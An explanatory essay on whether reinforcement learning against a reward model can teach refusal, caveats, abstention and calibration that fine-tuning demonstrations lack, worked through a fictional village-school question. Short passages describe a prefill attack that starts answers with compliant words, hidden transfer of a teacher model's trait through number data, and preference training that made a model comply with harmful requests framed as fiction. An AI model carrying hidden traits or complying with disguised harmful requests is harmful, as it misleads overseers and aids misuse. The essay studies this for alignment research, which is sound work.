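# Can reinforcement learning against a reward model teach behaviours that supervised demonstrations lack?

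## How demonstrations and reward models train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers usually start by training the model to reproduce example answers, called demonstrations. They then have the model write its own answers, score those with a separate reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2022, and developers of chat models still use it, now alongside several newer methods.

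Demonstrations can cover only a limited range of behaviour. Developers also want a model to decline harmful requests (refusal), add a warning or qualification where an answer needs one (a caveat), say "I don't know" when it does not know (abstention), and state a confidence that matches how often it is right (calibration). If the demonstrations contain few or no examples of these behaviours, whether the second step, reinforcement learning, can still teach them depends largely on how each step changes the model's probabilities. A single example question is enough to trace those changes.

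Say a user asks when the village school in Harrowmere opened. It opened in 1861, but the date appears nowhere in the model's training text, so the model does not know it. The model could give a confident wrong answer: "The school opened in 1874." It could hedge: "Probably in the second half of the nineteenth century, but I'm not sure of the year." Or it could abstain: "I don't know." (The village is fictional, and so are the numbers attached to it below.)

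### Pre-training and demonstrations

In pre-training, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a passage gives the probability of the whole passage. The result is a base model, which continues text but isn't specifically trained to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. It might likewise follow the Harrowmere question with four more questions about the village.

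Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns this into an assistant. The model being trained goes by the name of the policy, written π: a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. For each demonstration, SFT minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the same as making the demonstrated answer as probable as possible, token by token. The loss function is the one from pre-training, except that developers usually compute it on the answer alone and skip the prompt.

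Suppose a contractor looks up the school and writes "The school opened in 1861." SFT raises the probability of those words. Because the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, the combined probability of the other answers falls by the same amount, but the loss contains no information that "1874" is a worse answer than "I don't know".

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is the classic version of the recipe. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. They made 16 passes over the data. Even within SFT, the model began overfitting after the first pass, as measured by the likelihood it gave to demonstrations held back from training, yet further passes kept improving people's ratings of its answers. Demonstration sets have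 since grown much larger. Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, trained on about a million examples, most of them written by other models.

### Comparisons and the reward model

People are better at comparing answers than at grading them. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues found early on that their labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked them to pick the best of four texts instead. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons from one reading of the prompt. The data was noisy, with labellers agreeing with one another about 73% of the time.

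A reward model condenses these comparisons into a score r for any answer. Developers typically take a language model, often the one that has just been through SFT, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then fit the scores to this formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the hedged answer about Harrowmere scores 1.0, the abstention 0.4 and the false date −0.6, the gap between the hedge and the false date is 1.6. Since σ(1.6) is about 0.83, the reward model predicts that a labeller will choose the hedge over the false date 83% of the time. The gap between the abstention and the false date is 1.0, which gives a prediction of 73% for the abstention. Adding ten to all three scores would not change these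 predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between scores.

Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeller's choice. If the labeller picks the hedge, the loss is 0.18 and the scores barely move. If the labeller picks "1874", the loss is 1.78 and the gap between the scores is corrected about five times as strongly. Over many labels, the gap settles where the predicted share of labels favouring the hedge matches the actual share.

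The scores reflect which answers labellers chose, not whether the date was 1861, and labellers who could not check the date might well have preferred the crisp wrong answer. Their choices also depend on the instructions they are given. When collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward model fitted to the training judgements uses no information from the evaluation judgements.

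### The reinforcement learning loop

With a reward model in hand, training runs in a loop. The policy produces answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(r(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

where b is a baseline, roughly the average score to expect on that prompt. The gradient term points towards making answer y more likely. Its multiplier is positive for an answer above the average and negative for one below.

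In a simplified example, the three Harrowmere answers are the only possible ones, and the policy after SFT gives the false date 70% of the time, the hedge 20% and the abstention 10%. A typical batch of ten answers has seven false dates, two hedges and one abstention, with an average score of −0.18. Each hedge scores 1.18 above that average, the abstention scores 0.58 above it, and each false date scores 0.42 below it. The update therefore makes hedging and abstaining more likely and the false date, "1874", less likely.

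Reinforcement learning algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the average reward for a prompt and limit the size of each update. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains an extra network to predict that average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), common in newer work, uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, and usually divides each reward's difference from that mean by the group's standard deviation.

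Left to itself the loop would chase the score wherever it led, so the standard objective includes a cost for moving away from the starting model:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In practice, training subtracts β log(π/π_ref) from each answer's score. If the probability of the hedge has risen from 20% to 80%, the log ratio is log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the penalty is 0.14 points at β = 0.1 and 1.39 points at β = 1.

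Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for this KL penalty. It preserves some variety in the answers and keeps the policy close to text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because people judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a third term, which rewards the policy for still predicting pre-training text, because reinforcement learning had lowered the policy's scores on standard language benchmarks.

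The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. For Harrowmere this gives:

| Answer | Score | After SFT | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" | −0.6 | 70% | 36% | under 0.1% |
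| Hedge | 1.0 | 20% | 50% | 99.9% |
| "I don't know" | 0.4 | 10% | 14% | 0.1% |

In the last row, abstention starts with an above-average score, so it becomes more common at first. With a weak penalty, though, hedges soon fill the batches and raise the average past 0.4, and the same loop then makes "I don't know" less common. A 0.6-point difference in score would leave a developer who wanted abstention with a model that always hedges. Real training runs stop well short of the exact optimum, but they move in this direction.

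### How this differs from imitation

In SFT the model trains on somebody else's text, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy trains on its own answers. The reward model therefore scores the answers the policy tends to produce, including the particular false dates it makes up. Ouyang and colleagues needed no human labels for the roughly 31,000 prompts used in this stage. Answers that the policy never produces, however, receive no score.

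Reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of a bad answer directly when its score is below average, and lowers it more for a worse score. A demonstration of "1861" makes "1874" less likely only as a side effect of making "1861" more likely.

Finally, reinforcement learning against a reward model doesn't require anyone to write the good answer. A contractor would have to compose a well-judged hedge about Harrowmere to demonstrate it, but a labeller only has to prefer it when the model produces one. This is much easier, though the labeller must still recognise that the hedge is better than a specific date.

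Rejection sampling combines elements of both methods. Developers draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt from the model, keep those that the reward model scores highest, and run ordinary SFT on them. The model thus learns to imitate its own best answers instead of human-written ones. However, developers discard the poor answers, so training does not directly make them less likely.

### Learning from comparisons without sampling

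Direct preference optimisation (DPO) dispenses with both the separate reward model and the loop. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which comes out as β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. The preference formula then contains nothing but the policy's own probabilities, and developers can fit the policy directly to the labellers' choices by minimising

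$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where y_c is the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. Take the hedge as chosen and "1874" as rejected, with β = 1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the formula gives the hedge a 50% chance of winning. Once the hedge has doubled from 20% to 40% and the false date has halved from 70% to 35%, it gives 80%.

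DPO makes rejected answers less likely and does not require people to write good ones, but in its basic form the policy does not train on its own answers. The pairs are fixed in advance and may come from other models. Developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen answers from a large model, Qwen 3 32B, and the rejected ones from a much smaller model in the same family, with 0.6 billion parameters.

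DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, and in practice the probabilities of both often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability moves to other answers, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert suggests this may be one reason reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better than DPO in direct comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well the method generalises to unfamiliar prompts compared with an explicit reward model. Results from DPO therefore need to be considered separately from evidence about what reinforcement learning can teach.

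### Verifiable rewards

The loop works with any grader, not only a learned model. A short program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run tests on code. Such a score is called a verifiable reward. Training against one of these programs works much like training against a reward model, but the policy has less to exploit, and many developers who train this way drop the KL penalty.

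For Harrowmere, the checker would return 1 if the answer contained "1861" and 0 otherwise, so a confident tone could not raise the score. But in this simplest form, it would also return 0 for "1874", the hedge and "I don't know". A developer who prefers abstention to a wrong date has to write that preference into the rule.

Some pipelines use both rule-based and learned rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model in four stages: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand demonstrations, reinforcement learning, rejection sampling with more SFT, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) adds that the first round of reinforcement learning used only rules, which covered accuracy, format and consistent language. DeepSeek added learned preference rewards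 in the last round, once the model's reasoning was solid enough to withstand them.

Much of the recent evidence on abstention and calibration comes from experiments with verifiable rewards, where the grader has the correct answer. These experiments test whether sampling answers and making them more or less likely can instil a behaviour that imitation did not. A reward model has no answer key and learns from labellers' preferences, so it favours "I don't know" over a plausible date such as 1874 only if labellers did. The experiments are therefore indirect evidence at best about whether training against a reward model teaches abstention.

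## What it means for a behaviour to be absent from the demonstrations

In the Harrowmere example, the only demonstration read "The school opened in 1861", yet after SFT the model still said "I don't know" 10% of the time. Abstention was missing from the demonstrations but not from the model's answers. A claim that reinforcement learning taught a model something new therefore depends on what kind of absence it started from. There are at least four:

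1. *Undemonstrated*: no demonstration shows the behaviour. To test for this, search the demonstrations for it, by wording and by meaning.
2. *Rare*: the fine-tuned model seldom produces it. To test for this, sample answers to prompts that call for the behaviour and count.
3. *Out of reach*: the base model gives it practically no probability. To test for this, sample heavily from the base model, under several prompt formats.
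4. *Mistimed*: the model produces the wording, but about as often when nothing calls for it as when something does. To test for this, compare the two rates.

"Practically no probability" needs a threshold, because a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability above zero. One option is to base the threshold on how many answers reinforcement learning will sample. If it samples a million answers and the behaviour occurs once in ten million, there is about a 90% chance that the reward model never scores an instance of it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, notes that a finite number of samples cannot separate the impossible from the very rare. A thousand samples without the behaviour show only that its rate is probably below 0.3%. Adding up the model's exact probabilities for a few dozen phrasings of "I don't know" gives a lower bound on the true rate.

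Mistiming is easy to miss. Say a developer writes "I don't know" as the answer to a random tenth of the training questions, and the model learns to do the same. Of 1,000 new questions, it knows the answers to 900. It will abstain on about 90 that it could have answered and about 10 that it couldn't. A model with perfect timing would also abstain 100 times, so the overall rate is no help. The gap between the two rates is:

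$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{called for}) - P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{not called for})$$

This is 0 for the random abstainer and 1 for the perfect one.

A model may have been pretrained on thousands of refusals from the web but fine-tuned on demonstrations that contain none. Such a model can almost certainly still produce refusals. Fine-tuning only on helpful answers makes those answers more likely, so whether refusals have become rare needs to be measured. If reinforcement learning then brings refusals back, it has strengthened an existing behaviour rather than created a new one.

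A caveat that is common in medical demonstrations but never appears in legal ones is harder to classify as present or absent. The demonstrations include "adds a warning" but not "warns that a legal answer may not hold in the user's country", and neither description is the correct one. They fit the rules "warn about medicine" and "warn when a mistake would have serious consequences" equally well, so only legal questions can show which rule the model learned. It is therefore sensible to specify both the wording of the behaviour and the condition under which it should appear before looking at any results.

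### Base models already refuse

Base models already refuse many harmful requests, though researchers used to assume that they did not. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) stated that base models do not refuse. A few months later, a blog post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, tested three base models on 100 harmful requests and counted answers that opened with phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the time on average, and their chat versions 90%. Both refused 3% of harmless requests. The difference between the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests was therefore 45 percentage points before any fine-tuning and 87 afterwards, so the base models had already learned much of when to refuse, as well as how to word a refusal.

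The earlier paper offers part of the explanation. It found that a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat models also exists in their base models. Removing this pattern almost eliminated refusals in two of the three base models in the blog post.

Chatbot text in the pre-training data probably accounts for some of this. Commenters on the post pointed out that the developers of Qwen2, a successor to one of the three models, had mixed instruction data into pre-training and used earlier Qwen models to write some of the text. But LLaMA 1, another of the three, was trained on web text collected before ChatGPT's release, and it also refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were blunter than a chatbot's. One of the post's writers guessed that it had learned them from ordinary people online saying they can't help because they don't know how.

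The rate also depends heavily on the prompt. Pythia, another older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant". It refused all of them when the prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, though many of these refusals gave inability as the reason. A low rate under one prompt format is weak evidence that the model cannot produce a behaviour.

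Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, followed a newer model, Olmo 3 7B, through its successive training stages. They made the test adversarial by starting each answer with a few compliant words and letting the model continue. A keyword detector then flagged both refusals and warnings:

| Stage of Olmo 3 7B | Answers flagged | Harmfulness (0–1) |
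|---|---|---|
| Base | 33% | 0.70 |
| After mid-training | 45% | 0.65 |
| After long-context training | 50% | 0.67 |
| After SFT | 46% | 0.59 |
| After DPO | 79% | 0.28 |
| After reinforcement learning | 87% | 0.45 |

Half the answers contained a refusal or a warning before SFT began. The flags and the harmfulness both rise between the last two rows, so some flagged answers presumably warned the user and then complied. The column is therefore a poor count of refusals, and the attack makes it hard to compare with the 48% from 2024. Under the same attack, the base version of Qwen2.5 14B reached 48%, while the base version of Llama 3.1 8B reached only 19%. Orgad and colleagues take Qwen's high rate as a sign that its pre-training data contained examples of aligned behaviour.

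Some researchers now deliberately add refusal dialogues to pre-training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) questions the assumption that pre-training yields a neutral starting point, and points to evidence that models drift back towards tendencies they learned during pre-training. A "base model" from 2026 may well have been trained on more chatbot conversations than any contractor could write.

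### Where the condition lies

Refusals, abstentions and caveats overlap in wording and are distinguished by the conditions for using them. Ai2's *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* describes a range from "I cannot assist with this" through admitting incapability to a disclaimer about possible errors.

Whether a model should refuse depends mostly on the request. Anyone who reads a request for bomb-making instructions can see that the model should refuse, so a demonstration written for one model also suits another. Demonstrations can still lack refusals, and fine-tuning on compliant answers can make refusals rare. A model can also wrongly refuse or comply in borderline cases, where the intent is unclear or a harmless question sounds dangerous.

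The caveats a response needs depend on the subject and on what the user stands to lose. Pre-training text contains many caveats, so a model can almost always produce them. If it fails, it will probably do so by leaving them out or by adding them to every response.

Calibrated uncertainty is different because when to express it depends on what the model has learned. A larger model might have learned the date from the Harrowmere parish records. "I don't know" would then be the right answer for the smaller model and the wrong answer for the larger one, so a demonstration set shared between them cannot be right for both. Every chat model can already produce the words "I don't know", so it mainly lacks the ability to use them at the right times.

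There are two partial ways around this. Developers can first test which facts a particular model can recall and write its demonstrations to match. Or the model can learn to hedge based on a visible cue, such as the obscurity of the village, which helps somewhat because models are less likely to recall obscure facts. With this cue, Δ would be above zero, but the model would hedge about some obscure places even when it could answer correctly, and would give confident wrong answers about famous places whose details it can't recall.

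The visible cue also complicates research. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using 213 sets of matched questions. Their unanswerable questions were about things such as fictional people, and they kept only questions that all six models declined. This suited their purpose, but it excluded the questions that calibration is about, which are those that one model could answer and another couldn't.

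In their measurements, a simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals, with 80–86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If the two behaviours overlap this much inside the models, demonstrations of safety refusals may teach some abstention even when the training set contains no examples of it.

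### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. The resulting model could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of the demonstrations was a dialogue.

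Thirteen of the demonstrations declined all or part of a request. On 30 sensitive test prompts, the model answered safely 80% of the time, including on 6 of the 10 prompts with malicious intent. The 80% includes any safe answers the base model would have given without those demonstrations. Unsafe answers were more common when the malice was implicit, so thirteen examples seem to have been enough to teach the model how to word a refusal but not quite enough to teach it when to refuse.

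If the hypothesis is right, SFT and reinforcement learning both select from the same set of behaviours. Either method could then bring out a behaviour in that set fairly easily, even if the demonstrations lack it, but neither could produce one outside it. The methods would differ in how efficiently and precisely they select.

Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis have a decent case. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance on tasks such as mathematics and coding kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, and called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that shallow changes to a base model made it safer and less toxic, but left a gap on mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering. This difference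 would be consistent with refusals being easier to select than calibrated uncertainty.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, reply that both sides were arguing about an undefined term. They also object that the shallow changes in the 2025 work, made only to the model's output layer, are an inefficient way to adapt a model, so their failure proves little. Their own measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, given access to the base model's weights. The three base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%.

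Their tasks did not include abstention, but the measure makes the question more precise. A list of everything a model doesn't know would never fit into 545 bytes. A program that short could get the model to say "I don't know" at the right times only by using a signal of ignorance already inside the model or a cue in the question. If the model has a good internal signal, calibrated uncertainty is a matter of selection after all, and a reward could plausibly connect the signal to the words. Rewarding tone will not create that signal if the model lacks it.

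### A clean test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reward model can teach abstention to a model whose demonstrations contain none. The experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Filter the demonstrations. Remove abstentions and hedges, and in at least one version remove safety refusals too.
2. Measure Δ in the base model and again after SFT, on questions sorted by whether this model can answer them.
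3. Run reinforcement learning twice from the same starting point, with the same prompts and number of steps. The two reward models should differ only in whether their training comparisons favour well-timed abstention.
4. Train another copy by supervised learning on equal data.
5. Measure Δ for every copy on new questions.

Filtering is harder if another model wrote the demonstrations. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studies how a student model can acquire a teacher's trait from data that never mention it. The researchers instruct a teacher to have a trait, collect strings of numbers it produces, and train students on them without the instruction. A keyword search would not find the trait in such data. Demonstrations written by humans, or by a teacher that doesn't abstain, are safer.

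For the measurements before training, Qu recommends fixing the predictions before anyone sees the results, and testing the abilities a behaviour requires separately from the behaviour itself. For abstention, these abilities would be producing the words on request and telling questions whose answers the model knows from those it doesn't. The second run of reinforcement learning is included because training also changes length and tone, and abstention could shift as a side effect.

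The developer can equalise the data by turning the labellers' preferred answers into demonstrations, which matches the human judgements, or by using rejection sampling, which matches the model's own answers and their scores. If rejection sampling does as well as reinforcement learning, the benefit came from selecting good answers, and making bad ones less likely added nothing.

A test of whether the base model supplies the condition would also be useful. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) describes such a test for refusals, which trains a model on the refusals alone, with the requests deleted, and checks whether it declines the right requests. However, the refusals explained which safety policy applied, so they revealed part of the condition.

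Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) come closest to a clean test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar, so they knew everything in its training data. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved only 17.5% of 80 new problems, and none of the 32 hardest, with 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve the hard problems within 16 attempts, while rejection sampling on the same prompts levelled off earlier. However, the grader was an answer checker, not a reward model, and the new behaviour was a shortcut built from steps the model could already perform.

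### Why most published comparisons fall short

Many comparisons are impossible because developers keep their training data secret. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that the released chat model Mistral 7B Instruct complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. Its developer has not disclosed the alignment data, so outsiders can't tell which training stage was responsible.

When the training recipe is public, the supervised model and the reinforcement learning model have usually not had equal data. Ouyang and colleagues' reinforcement learning drew on labellers' rankings that their SFT model never used, so its advantage over that model could come from the method or from the extra human judgement.

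Open pipelines such as Olmo's solve the secrecy problem, but each stage introduces both a new method and new data, so either could explain the jump from 46% to 79% in the Olmo table. Orgad and colleagues call for a more controlled study. The direction of the effect is also unsettled. Ai2 describes experiments by the interpretability company Goodfire in which preference training made an Olmo model *more* likely to comply with harmful requests, for example when the user presented them as fiction.

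Talkie is a 13-billion-parameter model trained on writing from before 1931, an unusual attempt to avoid chatbot-era text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, built its first demonstrations from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then ran an online form of DPO with a modern Claude model as the judge. An earlier, smaller version came out of this stage "speaking in listicles". This is weak evidence that the judge taught a new style, because cookbooks and encyclopedias are full of lists, some later text had leaked into the pre-training data, and the team reports no rate for lists before the preference training. The team also trained a model with the same architecture on modern web text. Running the same filtered experiment on both models would show how much a behaviour depends on the base model's pre-training data.

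## Why imitation does not teach a model when to say "I don't know"

The people who write demonstrations can't see what a particular model has learned. Leo Gao, an AI researcher, argued in 2021 that imitation therefore leaves models badly calibrated, whereas reinforcement learning rewards calibration. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a talk at UC Berkeley in April 2023. The same month, Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote it out in more detail. Put together, the argument goes like this:

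1. A model carries some signal of whether it knows an answer.
2. The person writing a demonstration can't see that signal.
3. Imitation therefore copies the demonstrator's confidence, whatever the model knows.
4. A reward on the model's own answers does depend on what it knows, because guesses are usually wrong.
5. So a reward can teach the model to abstain where it would probably be wrong.

Researchers have since tested whether models carry such a signal and whether imitation has this effect. The results are mixed on both.

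### Do models carry a signal of what they know?

In an earlier interview with the podcast TalkRL, Schulman pointed out that when a model gives a next token an 80% probability, that token is the right one about 80% of the time. The pre-training loss pushes the model towards this calibration. Schulman inferred that models "definitely have the information" to be calibrated about longer answers too.

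In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. For the training data, they sampled 30 of the model's answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and marked them. When a new trivia question the model usually got right was paired with one it usually got wrong, its prediction was higher for the former in 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. On a story-completion task outside the training data, the figure was only 61%. It rose to 85% once they added that task and two others to the training.

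The predictions also changed sensibly with the prompt. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance of answering correctly. The prediction rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

However, much of this signal could come from the general difficulty of the question instead of what the particular model knows. Kadavath and colleagues checked this with two 12-billion-parameter models with different pre-training data, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Each model's average prediction was only about six percentage points higher on the questions it could answer itself (roughly 47% against 41%).

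Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, found even less. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict whether it would answer exam questions correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B, trained to do the same, reached 78.2%. Neither model had a clear advantage in predicting its own performance. Exam questions may be a poor test of this, because what a model happens to have learned probably matters more for obscure facts like the Harrowmere date.

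The argument survives this, I think one can fairly say, in a weaker form.

To learn when to say "I don't know", a model needs only a signal that training can connect to those words. An estimate of which questions tend to get wrong answers would be enough. But Xiao and colleagues' predictors learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong. Contractors writing demonstrations don't have those marks, though they could write better demonstrations if they did.

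A model can also have a signal of whether it knows an answer and fail to use it. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model gave well-calibrated probabilities when it chose among listed answers. When they replaced the last option with "none of the above", its accuracy and calibration fell sharply, and it chose the new option too rarely. The signal may also be crude. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which the mechanism for recognising a familiar entity seemed to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. A model could therefore recognise the name of a famous school and give an opening date without knowing the correct one.

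### What imitation copies

The contractor who wrote "The school opened in 1861" had looked the date up. Say the model has not learned it and spreads its guesses evenly over 50 years, giving each a 2% chance. If contractors always look up the answer and state it, the best possible imitation of them is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P_{\text{demo}}(y \mid x, h),$$

where h is the fact that the contractor looked up. The model has to fill in h with a guess and then write what a contractor would write if that guess were true. It states a single year, in a contractor's confident tone, and is right 2% of the time. Abstaining would make it a worse imitator.

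In its coverage of the Berkeley talk, the technology news site The Decoder reports an example from Schulman. A fine-tuning set includes a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, along with the correct answer, "Solo". If the film was missing from the pre-training data, this demonstration trains the model to answer without having the information. Conversely, a contractor who abstains on a question the model could have answered trains it to withhold information it has.

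Goldberg adds that the model might just memorise "Solo", which would be harmless but not very useful. The harm comes if it learns a general habit of producing a plausible answer whether or not it knows the answer. The same problem arises when a larger model such as ChatGPT writes the demonstrations for a smaller one.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this conjecture in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trace it to Gao, Schulman and Goldberg, among others. They sampled 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S and classified a fact as unknown if every answer was wrong. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

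The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did almost no harm if training stopped when accuracy on held-back questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, but they did a lot after 50 passes. With half the facts unknown, accuracy on new questions fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8%. With all of them unknown, accuracy on facts the base model had reliably recalled fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The damage spread to types of question absent from the fine-tuning data, which Gekhman and colleagues took as a sign that the model was learning to give answers that had no basis in its existing knowledge.

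A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), suggests a different cause. Kaplan and colleagues taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the lifelike names lowered accuracy on facts the model already knew by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4. Both sets trained the model to give answers it could not have known, so they should have done similar damage if the model were just learning to answer even when it didn't know. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

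This makes the 2024 result weaker evidence for Gao and Schulman's argument, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about whether a model guesses or abstains when asked about facts it never knew. Both experiments instead count facts that a model knew and then lost.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing that. They fine-tuned a small base model, Qwen3 4B, on 3,468 crowd-sourced demonstrations and asked it for biographies of 500 people. It declined only 4 times, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of the claims it made. They then cut the demonstrations down to claims that the base model could recall and repeated the experiment. The new model declined 252 times, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of the claims it made, but the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. This cutting could also turn a demonstration into a refusal when too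 little of it was left, so the new model may have learned to decline partly from examples of declining.

### The threshold for answering

Suppose a grader gives a reward of a for a correct answer, −b for a wrong one and c for abstaining, and the model has a probability p of being right. Answering earns pa − (1 − p)b on average, which is more than c when

$$p > \frac{b + c}{a + b}.$$

With rewards of 2, −3 and 0, the threshold is 0.6. The simple checker described earlier gives 1 for the right date and 0 for anything else, so its threshold is 0 and abstaining never earns a model more reward than guessing.

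Nobody has to tell the model what p is. On a question it gets right 80% of the time, answering earns 1.0 on average under the 2, −3, 0 scheme and abstaining earns 0, so the updates make "I don't know" less likely. On the Harrowmere question, where its chance of success is 2%, answering earns −2.9 on average, so the updates make "I don't know" more likely. The same parameters produce both answers, so training tends to strengthen any differences in the model's internal representations of the two questions that predict success.

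If there are no such differences, the model can only learn to treat every question the same way. A model that was right 70% of the time overall would always answer, and one that was right 50% of the time would always abstain. Neither would have learned when to say "I don't know", so the argument depends heavily on the signal.

The calculation also treats p as fixed, but training can change it. About once in 50 attempts the model will guess "1861", and the reward will make that date more likely. Training on the question for long enough might teach the model the date instead of teaching it to abstain. Goldberg acknowledges that lucky guesses could encourage guessing for a while, but expects the many wrong ones to outweigh them in the long run. Goldberg also suggests roughly similar rewards, with a high score for correct answers, a fairly low score for abstaining and a strongly negative score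 for errors, and warns that they are hard to get right. If the penalty for errors is too large, the model will abstain on questions it could have answered.

### A threshold set by labellers

With a learned reward model, a, b and c follow from the labellers' preferences rather than being chosen directly. For example, suppose that 90% of the time labellers prefer a correct answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 90% preference corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. Setting the score for "I don't know" at 0 gives a = 2.2, b = 2.2 and c = 0, so the threshold is 0.5.

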